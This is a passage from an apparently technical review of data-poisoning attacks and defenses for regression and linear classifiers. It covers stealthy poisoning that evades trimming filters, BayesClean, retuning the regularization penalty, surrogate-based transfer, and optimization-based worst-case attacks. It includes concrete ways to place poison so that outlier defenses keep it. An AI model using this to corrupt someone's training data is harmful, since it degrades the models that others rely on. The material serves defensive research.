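The MSE figures are hard to interpret because they appear to be measured on the points that the defense kept, and any defense can lower that error by deleting the records that are hardest to predict. For LASSO on the house data with 20% poison, Proda's MSE was 0.005, while the clean model's was 0.03. On the bicycle data it was about $10^{-19}$, against 0.015 for the clean model. Wen and colleagues see these lower errors as a sign that Proda also removes bad records from the clean data, but they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts new records.

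Proda uses the poisoning rate to set the number of groups and to decide how many points to keep. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20% if the rate is unknown. When they assumed 10% and the true rate was 20%, the MSE on the house data was 0.075, two and a half times the clean MSE. When they assumed too much poison, the MSE stayed below the clean MSE, so they conclude that a high guess only adds computing time. Müller and colleagues measured the error on separate test data and found that high guesses do harm. Their measurement is the better guide, because deleting too many points always improves the fit to the points that remain.

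### Trimming in 2025 and 2026

TRIM is still a standard baseline for new regression defenses, but it has done less well in recent tests. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tests TRIM, Proda, Huber regression and Sever, the gradient-based filter described earlier, against attacks that keep poisoning points close to the clean data. TRIM, Proda and Sever mostly help when there is little poison and do worse as it increases. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defenses leave the model worse off than no defense.

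The study also found that trimming can fail even when the defender knows exactly how many points are poisoned. In a synthetic example, TRIM failed to remove all the poisoned points once they exceeded about 24% of the data. This is probably because, as with the older methods, enough poison moves the model so far that the genuine points have the larger residuals. The same paper introduces BayesClean, a defense that needs no estimate of the poisoning rate. It uses a Bayesian linear model, which gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction, and rejects points outside that range.

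Some alternatives have provable guarantees, but each needs conditions that real data may not meet. Some robust regression algorithms assume that the features and noise have no heavy tails, or that the features vary in only a few directions. Jagielski and colleagues made this objection in 2018. The 2026 study repeats it and adds that the assumptions are least likely to hold when attackers try to avoid detection.

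*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* reviews the guarantees for linear models. Researchers have derived bounds for gradient-based attacks and for data changes of limited size. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record affects the result much, gives statistical guarantees in some settings.

Another approach in that review is to train several models on separate parts of the data. In a simple version for regression, the defender divides the records into 51 parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and predicts the median of their 51 outputs. An attacker who inserts ten points can corrupt at most ten models, so wherever the points are placed, the median stays between the 16th and 36th smallest of the 51 predictions the models would have made without the poison. This guarantee doesn't require the defender to find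 the poison or estimate its rate. But each model is trained on only about a fiftieth of the data, and with 467 clean house records that leaves about nine houses to fit 275 columns.

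## Regression attacks limited to points that look normal

TRIM deletes the points with the largest residuals, so an attacker can evade it by keeping the residuals of the poisoned points small. In January 2026, Javier Carnerero-Cano, Luis Muñoz-González, Phillippa Spencer and Emil Lupu published *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which presents such an attack and a defense against it. Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, had already proposed a stealthy attack on regression and a defense built on Bayesian linear regression.

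Extreme points do the most damage per point, but they are easy to spot, and a defender who spots them may throw away the whole training set, which defeats the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker will often prefer many mildly wrong points to a few extreme ones, especially when extra points are easy to add. In their example, a network of sensors, only a few suppliers make the devices, so an attacker who can break into one can usually break into many.

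### Damage against the risk of detection

The attacker maximizes a weighted difference of two quantities:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \alpha\, L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p),$$

where $\hat w$ is the model that the learner trains on the clean and poisoned data together. $L$ is the loss on the validation set, as before, and $R$ is the risk of detection. The number $\alpha$, which has no connection with the earlier uses of the letter, lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on hiding.

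Koh and colleagues' attacks on SVMs had fixed limits because their attacker knew the filters. This attacker doesn't know which defense the learner uses, and must therefore weigh damage against the risk of detection.

To compute $R$, the attacker fits a line to the clean data and finds $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. They then shift the line up by $\sigma$, measure the loss of the poisoning points against it, do the same with the line shifted down by $\sigma$, and multiply the two losses. For one poisoning point at a vertical distance $h$ from the clean line, this gives

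$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(h^2 - \sigma^2)^2.$$

The risk is 0 when $h$ is $\sigma$, $\sigma^4/4$ when the point lies on the line, and $16\sigma^4$ when it is $3\sigma$ away. It is therefore lowest at the edges of the band between the two shifted lines, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the function as penalizing points near those edges. A low risk there still makes sense for an attacker, because many genuine points lie about that far from the line, and a point on the line does no harm.

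Squared distance $h^2$ would be a simpler measure of risk, but it doesn't work because damage is also roughly proportional to $h^2$ when the poisoning points are a small share of the data. The difference between two multiples of $h^2$ is greatest either on the line or as far from it as possible, so the attacker jumps between these extremes as $\alpha$ changes. The next table shows this for a point that can move up to $3\sigma$ from the line, with damage and risk both scaled to equal 1 at that distance.

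| $\alpha$ | Best distance, risk as a product of two losses | Best distance, risk as $h^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2σ | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.6σ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.1σ | Any |
| 0.7 | 3σ | 3σ |
| 1 | 3σ | 3σ |

The attacker optimizes the points in batches, and the formula multiplies the average losses of the whole batch, which has a side effect the paper doesn't discuss. If all the points in a batch lie $\sigma$ above the line, the risk is 0. If half lie $\sigma$ above and half $\sigma$ below, the risk is $\sigma^4$, four times the risk of leaving them all on the line. The formula therefore discourages an attacker from tilting the line by putting points above it at one end and below it at the other, even though a defender who looks at the size of each residual would see no difference between a batch split this way and one that lies entirely $\sigma$ above the line.

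### Putting damage and risk on one scale

The two parts of the objective have different units and can differ greatly in size. Suppose $\sigma = 1$, the model is a constant, and a batch makes up 7.5% of the data. Placing the whole batch at a distance of 3 raises the validation loss by about 0.025 and the risk to 16. Even at $\alpha = 0.9$, the attacker's best distance is about 1.025, almost exactly $\sigma$. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same behavior in a synthetic example, where the poisoning points were outliers at $\alpha = 1$ but already close to the clean data at $\alpha = 0.6$.

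Their remedy is to divide each part by a reference value:

1. Run the attack once with $\alpha = 1$, record the risk of each batch, and use the highest value as the reference for risk.
2. Before each batch, train the model on the current data, including the earlier batches, and use its validation loss as the reference for damage.

With this scaling, the points moved gradually from outliers to ordinary-looking positions as $\alpha$ fell.

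Ideally, the damage reference would be the largest loss the batch could cause, but that depends on the earlier batches, so the attacker uses the loss before the batch instead. This reference rises as the model gets worse, so the same absolute increase in loss counts for less in later batches, which leads the attacker to favor avoiding detection. The reference values also depend on the data set, so an $\alpha$ of 0.3 represents a different trade-off, in error per unit of risk, on loan data than on house prices.

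### Differentiating through the training steps

Instead of the optimality conditions, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the method that Muñoz-González and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, which differentiates backwards through the steps of training. The learner starts at $w_0$ and takes $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t).$$

The attacker stores every $w_t$ and then goes through the list backwards. They keep two running quantities: $a$, the effect of a change in the current weights on the attacker's objective, and $g$, the gradient for the poisoning point. At the end of training, $a$ is $\nabla_w L(D_{\text{val}}, w_T)$, scaled by its weight in the objective, and $g$ contains only the direct effect of the point's position on the risk. For each step from the last to the first, the attacker updates

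$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\, B_t^\top a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta\, H_t\, a,$$

where $B_t$ and $H_t$ are the mixed derivative and the second-derivative matrix at $w_t$. The attacker only needs products of these matrices with $a$, never an inverse. The same procedure gives the gradient for the response.

This can take only a few steps, as the example of a line through the origin shows. The four clean points are the same as before, and the poisoning point is at $(0.5, 0)$. If the learner minimizes half the MSE, starting from a slope of 0 with $\eta = 1$, the slope is 0.892 after five steps and 0.909 after full training. The backward pass through the five steps gives an attack gradient of 0.039, compared with the exact value of 0.038. Training for only two steps would give 0.034. Most of the five-step result comes from the last two steps, because each step backwards multiplies $a$ by 0.45.

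For each batch, the attacker starts from copies of random training points, follows this gradient for 50 to 120 rounds on the linear models, then freezes the batch and starts the next. The attacker retrains the model from scratch in every round.

### Four data sets and up to 45% poison

| Data set | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 |
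| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 |

The researchers raised the poisoning rate from 0% to 45% in steps of 7.5 percentage points and averaged the results over ten random splits. The poisoning points replaced clean ones, so at 45% the training set had also lost almost half of its clean data.

They measured error as the test MSE divided by the average squared response. Because they had scaled the responses to an average of 0, a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1. They plotted each defense's gain, which is the percentage by which it lowers this error. If the undefended error is 0.5, a defense that lowers it to 0.4 has a gain of 20%, and one that raises it to 0.6 has a gain of −20%.

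Without a defense, the error was higher for larger values of $\alpha$, as expected. Even at $\alpha = 1$, where the attacker makes no attempt to hide and the defenses should work best, some of them helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, and made the model worse at higher ones. Huber regression performed poorly at every setting of $\alpha$, except on the appliance data. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most defenses had a negative gain.

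Some of these failures come from how the researchers set up the defenses. They set TRIM and Sever to reject 40% of the data at every poisoning rate, reasoning that the attacker might control up to 45%. At a rate of 7.5%, a defender who deletes 40 of every 100 points deletes at least 32 genuine ones, and Müller and colleagues had already found that deleting too many points raises the test error. When the attacker puts most of the weight on hiding, the poison does little damage, so deleting the points can easily do more harm than the poison. The researchers did not test iTrim, the version of TRIM that estimates the poisoning rate.

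Proda was at an even greater disadvantage because the researchers gave it random groups of five points, and even the data set with the fewest features, 13, requires groups of at least 14. They used groups of five because larger ones take too long.

The undefended model also differed from an ordinary least-squares fit. The learner started from zero and stopped after 30 to 70 gradient steps, with no penalty on the weights. Thirty steps bring the weights within a few percent of the solution in directions where the loss curves strongly, but only about a quarter of the way where it curves a tenth as much. Stopping early therefore works like a penalty. Huber regression ran for up to 10,000 iterations with a tiny penalty, so part of its disadvantage may have come from the longer training.

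The researchers' small synthetic examples are better evidence against trimming. Genuine points follow $y = 0.8x$ with noise, and the poisoning points stay within the range of ordinary data. In one example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and the line it fitted was further from the true line than the one fitted without a defence.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also attacked neural networks with two hidden layers on the loan and heart data. Without a defense, the error was higher than for linear regression, and most defenses again failed against the stealthier attacks.

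### How much more poison a stealthy attack needs

The researchers plot the error for several values of $\alpha$ but do not work out how many more points an attacker needs when the points must look normal. A simple case for estimating this is a regression with no features, where the model is a single number, the average response. Suppose the genuine responses are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every poisoning point has the response $h$. At a poisoning rate $r$ the model predicts $rh$, so an attacker who halves $h$ has to double $r$ to cause the same shift.

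Hiding gains the attacker something that the shift doesn't show. A defense that deletes large residuals needs the poisoned points to fit worse than the genuine ones. The mean squared residual is $(1-r)^2h^2$ for the poison and $\sigma^2 + r^2h^2$ for the genuine data, and the two are equal when

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{h^2}\right).$$

Carnerero Cano calls the number of poisoning points at which this happens the "poisonability" and works it out for linear regression in his thesis.

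| Distance of the poison, $h$ | Poisoning rate that shifts the prediction by 0.3σ | Poisoning rate at which the poison fits as well as genuine data |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 10% | 44% |
| 2σ | 15% | 38% |
| 1.5σ | 20% | 28% |
| 1.2σ | 25% | 15% |
| 1σ | 30% | 0% |

An attacker who moves from $3\sigma$ to $1.2\sigma$ needs 2.5 times as many points, but those points fit the trained model better than the genuine data do, so a defender who deletes the worst-fitting points will mostly delete genuine ones. This probably explains why TRIM failed above 24% poison in the synthetic example described earlier.

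### BayesClean

BayesClean's Bayesian linear regression treats the weights as uncertain, and the resulting variance decides how far from the prediction a point may lie. For an input $x$, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu = m^\top x, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^\top S\, x, \qquad S = (\beta X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $m$ is the average of the weights that remain plausible after training and the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. The term $1/\beta$ is the variance of the noise in the responses. The term $x^\top S x$ is the uncertainty about the weights, which grows for unusual inputs and shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm learns $\beta$ and $\lambda$ from the training data.

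Points within $c_1 s$ of the prediction are accepted, points between $c_1 s$ and $c_2 s$ go to a person for inspection, and the rest are rejected. In the experiments, the researchers set $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 1.5$ for every data set and rejected the middle group too.

The defender doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate, because the estimated noise adjusts to the poison. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data increases the squared residuals, which raises $1/\beta$ and widens the band. In the model with no features, the estimated variance is $(1-r)(\sigma^2 + rh^2)$, which grows with the first poisoning points only if $h$ is larger than $\sigma$. If the attacker places every point exactly $\sigma$ from the average, so that $h = \sigma$, the variance shrinks slightly.

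The published rule mistakenly compares $|y|$ with $|\mu + c_1 s|$ instead of comparing $|y - \mu|$ with $c_1 s$. For a prediction of $-2s$, it rejects a point that lies exactly on the prediction. The accompanying text describes a band around the prediction, and the code presumably implements that.

Against aggressive attacks at low poisoning rates, BayesClean did about as well as the other defenses. It outperformed most of them when more than 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, including when the poison points were made to look normal. As the poisoning rate rose, TRIM, Sever and Proda got worse, while BayesClean's gain was steadier and sometimes increased. In the synthetic example, BayesClean still removed the poison when 30% of the data were poisoned.

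The closest competitor was DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which looks for the training points that most affect the error on a small set of trusted data. It did well when the trusted set was about 3% as large as the training data, except on the Boston house prices, where the trusted set was eight houses. BayesClean needs no trusted data.

On neural networks BayesClean was competitive in most cases, although its variance still comes from a linear model. Some of the gains were negative.

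A band of half a standard deviation on either side is so narrow that, if the noise is normally distributed and there is no poison, about 62% of the genuine points lie outside it. The paper doesn't report how many genuine points BayesClean deleted.

Rejecting all the poison may not repair the model either. Suppose, in the model with no features, that 30% of the points are poisoned and lie at $1.5\sigma$. The model predicts $0.45\sigma$, and the band runs from about $-0.09\sigma$ to $0.99\sigma$. BayesClean rejects every poisoning point, but it keeps only the genuine points closest to the wrong prediction, and their average is $0.41\sigma$. TRIM's repeated rounds partly remedy this, but BayesClean, as published, makes only one pass.

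### Testing the assumptions

The attacker knows the training data, features, model and learner's objective but ignores the defense, so what the researchers call a worst case is one only for an undefended model. They did not test an attacker with surrogate data. They also scaled the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean points, which a real defender wouldn't have, and left poisoning of the scaling step for future work.

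The high poisoning rates are more plausible for some data than for others. Most earlier studies stopped at 20%. The argument about cheap, identical sensors fits the appliance data reasonably well, but an attacker who wants to falsify 45% of a set of loan or heart-patient records can't rely on a shared hardware flaw. BayesClean's clearest advantage is at the rates that are least plausible for such records.

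The researchers did not test BayesClean against an attacker who knows about it, and this is the most serious gap. The attack they did test may even favor the defense. An attacker who cares only about hiding aims to place points $\sigma$ from the clean line, but BayesClean accepts only points within half a standard deviation of the prediction. In the model with no features, BayesClean rejects points at $\sigma$ until they make up 60% of the data.

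An attacker who knows that $c_1 = 0.5$ can place the points just inside the band, at a response of $0.63\sigma$ with the same 30% of poison. The undefended model then predicts $0.19\sigma$, a minor error. BayesClean keeps all the poison but only about a third of the genuine points, so poison makes up 56% of what is left, and the refitted model predicts $0.43\sigma$. The defense more than doubles the shift caused by these ordinary-looking responses. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a regression with many features.

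## Regularization strength and attacks on models the attacker does not know

A learner can defend against poisoning without deleting outliers by penalizing large weights more heavily, so that no single point moves the model far. For an SVM, this means lowering $C$, the cap on each training point's dual variable. In ridge regression, a larger $\lambda$ increases the matrix $H$, whose inverse appears in the attack gradient.

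### The effect of the penalty on one slope

In the earlier example of a line through the origin, four clean points satisfy $y = x$ and the attacker adds a point at $(x_c, 0)$. If the learner minimizes half the MSE plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the poisoned slope is

$$\hat w = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + x_c^2 + 5\lambda},$$

where 5 is the number of training points. The table shows the result for $x_c = 1$, the most harmful position in the box.

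| $\lambda$ | Slope without poison | Slope with poison | Clean MSE without poison | Clean MSE with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.862 | 0.625 | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.417 | 0.123 | 0.213 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the poison moves the slope by 0.139, about half as far as it does without a penalty. But the predictions are worse, because this attacker and the penalty both pull the slope toward zero.

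The penalty helps when the poison makes a weight too large. Suppose the four clean points all have $y = 0$, so the feature is irrelevant, and the attacker adds a point at $(1, 1)$. The slope rises from 0 to 0.286 without a penalty but only to 0.167 with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the penalty cuts the clean MSE from 0.051 to 0.017. Without the poison, the penalty would add no error, because the correct slope is 0. A model with hundreds of features usually has many weights that should be near zero. The attacker can inflate many of them, so the penalty has more chance to help.

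### Choosing lambda again after the attack

The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the poison. If the clean points satisfy $y = x/2$ and the attacker adds $p$ copies of $(1, 1)$, the fitted slope is too steep. A learner with some trustworthy data can correct it exactly by setting $\lambda$ to the poisoning rate, $p/(4+p)$, which is 0.2 for one copy and 0.33 for two. An attacker who expects this will add a point at $(1, 0)$ instead. This lowers the slope to 0.357, and no positive $\lambda$ can raise it. The clean MSE is then 0.013, the same as with a point at $(1, 1)$ and a learner that never changes $\lambda$.

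Earlier attacks, including those of Biggio and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, kept the regularization strength fixed however much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that this makes learners look more fragile than they are. Their learner chooses $\lambda$ on a small clean validation set, and their attacker tries to raise the loss on the same set:

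$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, \lambda, w).$$

The attacker and the learner can both follow a gradient. The derivative of the trained weights with respect to the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is $\partial \hat w/\partial\lambda = -H^{-1}\hat w$, which has the same form as the derivative with respect to a poisoning point. In each round, the algorithm moves the poisoning points up their gradient and $\lambda$ down its own. It computes both gradients by differentiating backwards through the training steps, as in the group's later attack on regression.

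As written, the formula has the learner choose $\lambda$ before the attacker responds. A learner who retunes $\lambda$ after the poisoning can do no worse than the formula's value. The algorithm may not find that value, because it stops at a point where neither side can gain by a small change. A low error may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

### Fixed and retuned penalties compared

These experiments mainly use logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability and is trained with a smooth loss similar to the hinge loss. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), a longer study, added neural networks and the LASSO penalty.

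| | 2021 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, neural networks |
| Penalty | Squared | Squared or absolute value |
| Images to separate | Digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers, dogs and fish | Digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, airplanes and frogs |
| Training examples | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted validation examples | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for airplanes and frogs |
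| Highest poisoning rate | 16.6% | 35% |

The poisoning points replaced clean ones, and each result is an average over ten random splits. The researchers compared a retuned penalty with three fixed ones: a very weak or absent penalty, a very strong one, and the one that cross-validation selected on clean data. In the 2023 digit experiments, the strong penalty had a weight of 1,000. That weight probably applies to the sum of the 5,000 losses, because the study's training steps would diverge with an average loss. If so, it corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.2 in the one-slope example.

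Test error rose steeply with the amount of poison under both the weak penalty and the one tuned on clean data. It rose much less under the strong penalty, but that model underfitted when there was no attack, especially on the airplanes and frogs. On clean data, the retuned penalty gave about the same error as an ordinary model, and at high poisoning rates its error was close to that of the strong penalty.

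Both studies present these errors as graphs. An earlier version of the work, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), gives one error value in its text, for a neural network that separates dogs from fish. Under a very weak penalty, a poisoning rate of 16.6% raised the test error to 12%. When the penalty was retuned, the error increased moderately and leveled off at a poisoning rate of about 10%.

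The chosen $\lambda$ grew with the poisoning rate in every case. In the 2023 study it stopped growing at the higher rates, so the penalty compensates for the poison only up to a certain rate. Without a penalty, the poison made the weights larger, as in the example with an irrelevant feature.

Squared and absolute-value penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2023 study, whereas ridge had resisted better than LASSO in the PDF experiment. The results may be compatible, because $\lambda$ wasn't retuned in the PDF experiment as the poison increased. Retuning protected accuracy better than it protected the choice of features. Kuncheva's index fell as the poison increased, and with a retuned $\lambda$ it generally lay between its values with no penalty and with the strong penalty. This is unsurprising, since the learner chose $\lambda$ to reduce validation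 loss, not to keep the same features.

For the neural networks, a separate penalty for each layer gave about the same test error as a single penalty. The penalties on the later layers grew faster, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues interpret as a sign that the attack affects those layers more. Regularization made a larger difference to the networks than to logistic regression, presumably because an attacker has more ways to change the decision boundary of a more flexible model.

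### The need for clean validation data

Retuning works only if the learner has validation data that the attacker has not touched. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advise organizations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly, but this may achieve nothing without clean validation data. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and validation parts come from the same data set, so any poison in it can end up in both.

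In the example with $y = x/2$, suppose one point in five is poison at $(1, 1)$ in both the training and validation data. Unpenalized least squares finds the slope that best fits this mixture, 0.643, so the learner chooses $\lambda = 0$, which does nothing to reduce the damage. With many features, cross-validation would still choose some penalty to control ordinary noise, but it would not increase the penalty to counter the poison. The fixed-$\lambda$ results are therefore too pessimistic only for a learner with trusted data, and may be about right for one without it.

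A learner without clean data can still set a strong penalty in advance, but this raises error when nobody attacks. A strong penalty may also interfere with other defenses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that, in some of Koh and colleagues' SVM experiments, stronger regularization seemed to make outlier filters less effective.

A larger trusted validation set can be worse for the defender, because in these experiments the attacker sees it too. Without a penalty, a larger set helped the attacker on the digits and on the airplanes and frogs, because the poisoning points no longer overfitted a small sample. With a retuned $\lambda$, a larger set gave a higher test error on the digits and the clothing, but a lower one on the airplanes and frogs.

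The studies don't report how well a model trained on the trusted examples alone would do. The poison would not affect such a model. In the 2021 study, the trusted set was a third the size of the training set, and digits such as 0 and 8 are easy to tell apart, so a model trained only on the trusted set might have matched the retuned model at high poisoning rates.

### Poison designed on a different model

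The regularization strength also matters to an attacker who doesn't know the learner's model and must design the poison on a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that poison tuned on surrogate data usually works, but their attackers knew the learning algorithm. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), the attacker knows the features but not the training data or the type of model, and cannot query the model.

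They trained each type of surrogate twice, once with a weak penalty and once with a strong one.

| Surrogate | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | $C = 100$ | $C = 0.01$ |
| SVM with RBF kernel | $C = 100$ | $C = 1$ |
| Logistic regression | $C = 10$ | $C = 0.01$ |
| Ridge | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 100$ |

The targets were these same eight models plus random forests and neural networks. The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoning points, a poisoning rate of up to 20%. In a second experiment, with 300 training images, the task was to tell whether a photograph of a face showed a particular person.

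### Three measures of transfer

To explain when poison carries over, Demontis and colleagues approximate the target's validation loss by a straight line around the poisoning point's starting position. If the attacker moves the point a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's attack gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla A \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla A$ is the target's own attack gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. This gives two measures:

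- The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert \nabla A \rVert$, sets the most that any attacker could gain from a small move. It is usually smaller for strongly regularized models.
- The alignment, $\cos\theta$, is the share of that maximum that an attacker with the surrogate obtains. If the surrogate's gradient points along $(3, 4)$ and the target's along $(4, 3)$, the alignment is 0.96, so the attacker loses only 4% by not knowing the target.

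The third measure is the variance of the surrogate's loss across training samples drawn from the same source. If the loss changes a lot from sample to sample, the best position for a poisoning point on one sample may be a poor one on another sample and against the target.

The linear approximation is least reliable for large changes, and the poisoning digits designed against strongly regularized SVMs changed visibly. The measures may help explain why one attack transfers better than another, but they don't predict how much error an attack will cause.

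### Results for digits and faces

When the attacker knew the target, the weakly regularized version of each learner was more vulnerable than the strongly regularized one. On the digits, the difference was significant for all four types of learner, with $p$-values of 0.02 for ridge and below 0.01 for the rest. Each test used ten repetitions, so a $p$-value of 0.02 means the weakly regularized model had the higher error in nine of them. On the faces, the difference was significant for ridge and both SVMs but not for logistic regression ($p = 0.10$).

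When the attacker didn't know the target model, the best surrogate was generally one with a similar level of regularization. However, strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates seemed to transfer better to linear classifiers in general. Alignment between the surrogate and the target correlated with how well the attack transferred. The variance of the surrogate's loss mattered less, and for SVM surrogates on the digits, higher variance even went with better transfer. On the faces, strongly and weakly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly on average ($p$-values from 0.11 to 0.75), which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

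In some cases the surrogate attack did more damage than the attack designed on the target itself, probably because the search on the target had stopped at a poor local maximum. Jagielski and colleagues similarly found that surrogate data sometimes worked better than the real training data.

Random forests resisted poisoning well, and so did neural networks when the attacker used strongly regularized linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few poisoned digits without changing how they classify the rest. But they attacked the networks only through surrogates. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked networks directly, weakly regularized ones were clearly vulnerable.

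### Linear and nonlinear learners

An earlier test by Muñoz-González and colleagues isolates the effect of not knowing the learning algorithm, because the attacker had the real training data. They used logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained with the squared loss) and a neural network with ten hidden neurons. One task was to detect spam from 54 features recording which words an email contained. The other was to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, from 400 features of a program's behavior. Each training set had 100 examples, and the attacker added up to 20 more.

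On the spam data, attacks designed on the target raised the error of the two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The neural network's error rose to as much as 25%. Poison designed on one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other and had a smaller but still noticeable effect on the neural network. Poison designed on the network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. An attacker who is unsure of the target's algorithm would therefore do better with a linear surrogate, at least for data sets this small.

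Demontis and colleagues recommend that a poisoning attacker find out how strongly the target is regularized and match it, but each of their targets had a fixed penalty. If the learner retunes the penalty on trusted data, it changes as poison is added, so the attacker would have to match a value that depends on the attack. They did not test this case, and neither did Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who gave their attacker the model, the training data and the trusted validation set.

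## How close gradient ascent comes to the worst possible attack

Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby local maximum, which may be well below the global one. StatP, which uses no gradients, sometimes did more damage than the gradient attacks of Jagielski and colleagues. A researcher who tests a model only with a weak attack may therefore overestimate its robustness.

Measuring how far gradient ascent falls short of the worst possible attack requires either finding that attack or computing an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. Researchers in mathematical optimization have tried both.

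### Turning two problems into one

Gradient attacks use the learner's optimality conditions to compute a derivative. An attacker can also use these conditions as constraints in an optimization problem and solve for the poisoning points and the weights together. The constraints allow only the weights that the learner would find.

For one poisoning point at $(x_c, 0)$ in the line example, the problem becomes

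$$\max_{x_c,\,w}\; 0.625\,(1-w)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\,(2.5 + x_c^2) = 2.5,\;\; 0 \le x_c \le 1.$$

The attacker's problem no longer contains a training problem, but its constraint is curved. The pairs $(x_c, w) = (0, 1)$ and $(1, 0.714)$ both satisfy the constraint. Their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.857)$, does not, because the learner would fit a slope of 0.909 at $x_c = 0.5$, so the permitted set is not convex. The attacker is also maximizing a squared error, a convex function that can have many separate local maxima on the edge of the permitted set. With more features, the constraints contain products of three unknowns: two coordinates of a poisoning point and a weight.

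Two kinds of solver can work on such a problem. A local solver improves a starting solution until no small change helps, so it can get stuck just as gradient ascent does. A global solver divides the permitted region into pieces, computes an upper bound on the damage in each, and discards any piece whose bound is below the damage from the best attack found so far. If it finishes, it has proved that the attack is optimal, and even if it runs out of time, it gives an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack could do.

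### Ridge regression with categorical features

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) applies a commercial solver to the single-level problem for linear regression, optimizing all the poisoning points at once or a batch at a time. It reports stronger attacks than a benchmark algorithm on two data sets. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach beat the gradient attack in almost all cases. The solver was local, so these attacks are not proven optimal.

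Şuvak and colleagues moved only the numerical features. They also tried treating the encoded categories as ordinary numbers and rounding them afterwards, but this did not improve the attack. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues included the categories in the optimization problem, with constraints that keep them valid. For example, if a house's neighborhood is encoded as ten columns, exactly one of the ten must equal 1. The problem then has both whole-number and continuous variables.

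Gurobi, a commercial global solver, could solve the attack problem only with a single poisoning point and at most two features of each type. With up to three poisoning points, the attacks it found were no better than those found by locally optimizing the numerical features alone. On data sets of the usual size, Gurobi did not get past its first step.

The researchers therefore used a heuristic for larger problems:

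1. Improve the numerical features with a local solver, one batch of poisoning points at a time, while the other poisoning points stay in the training data.
2. For each poisoning point, try two sets of categories, one with the highest weight for every categorical feature and one with the lowest. Keep the set that puts the prediction further from the point's false response, provided that it increases the damage, and refit the model.
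3. Run the local solver on the numerical features again.

For example, a poisoning point with a false price of 0 gets the neighborhood and building type that raise the predicted price most, which places it as far below the fitted line as its categories allow.

Keeping all the poisoning points in the data during step 1 strengthens the attack even without other changes. Şuvak and colleagues added the batches one at a time, so they chose the early batches without accounting for the later ones. Keeping all the points raised the MSE by up to 7.8% on the house prices but by less than 1% on the medical data, which have only three numerical features.

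Each training set had 300 records, and the attacker chose 4% to 20% of them to copy and falsify, which probably means 12 to 60 poisoning points. The house data had 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and the medical data had 3 numerical and 38 categorical. The table gives the MSE on the clean training records, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | Poison | MSE, Şuvak and colleagues' attack | MSE, with categories | Increase | Time in seconds |
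|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 4% | 0.0103 | 0.0110 | 6.9% | 779 → 1,051 |
| Houses | 8% | 0.0136 | 0.0148 | 8.8% | 823 → 1,156 |
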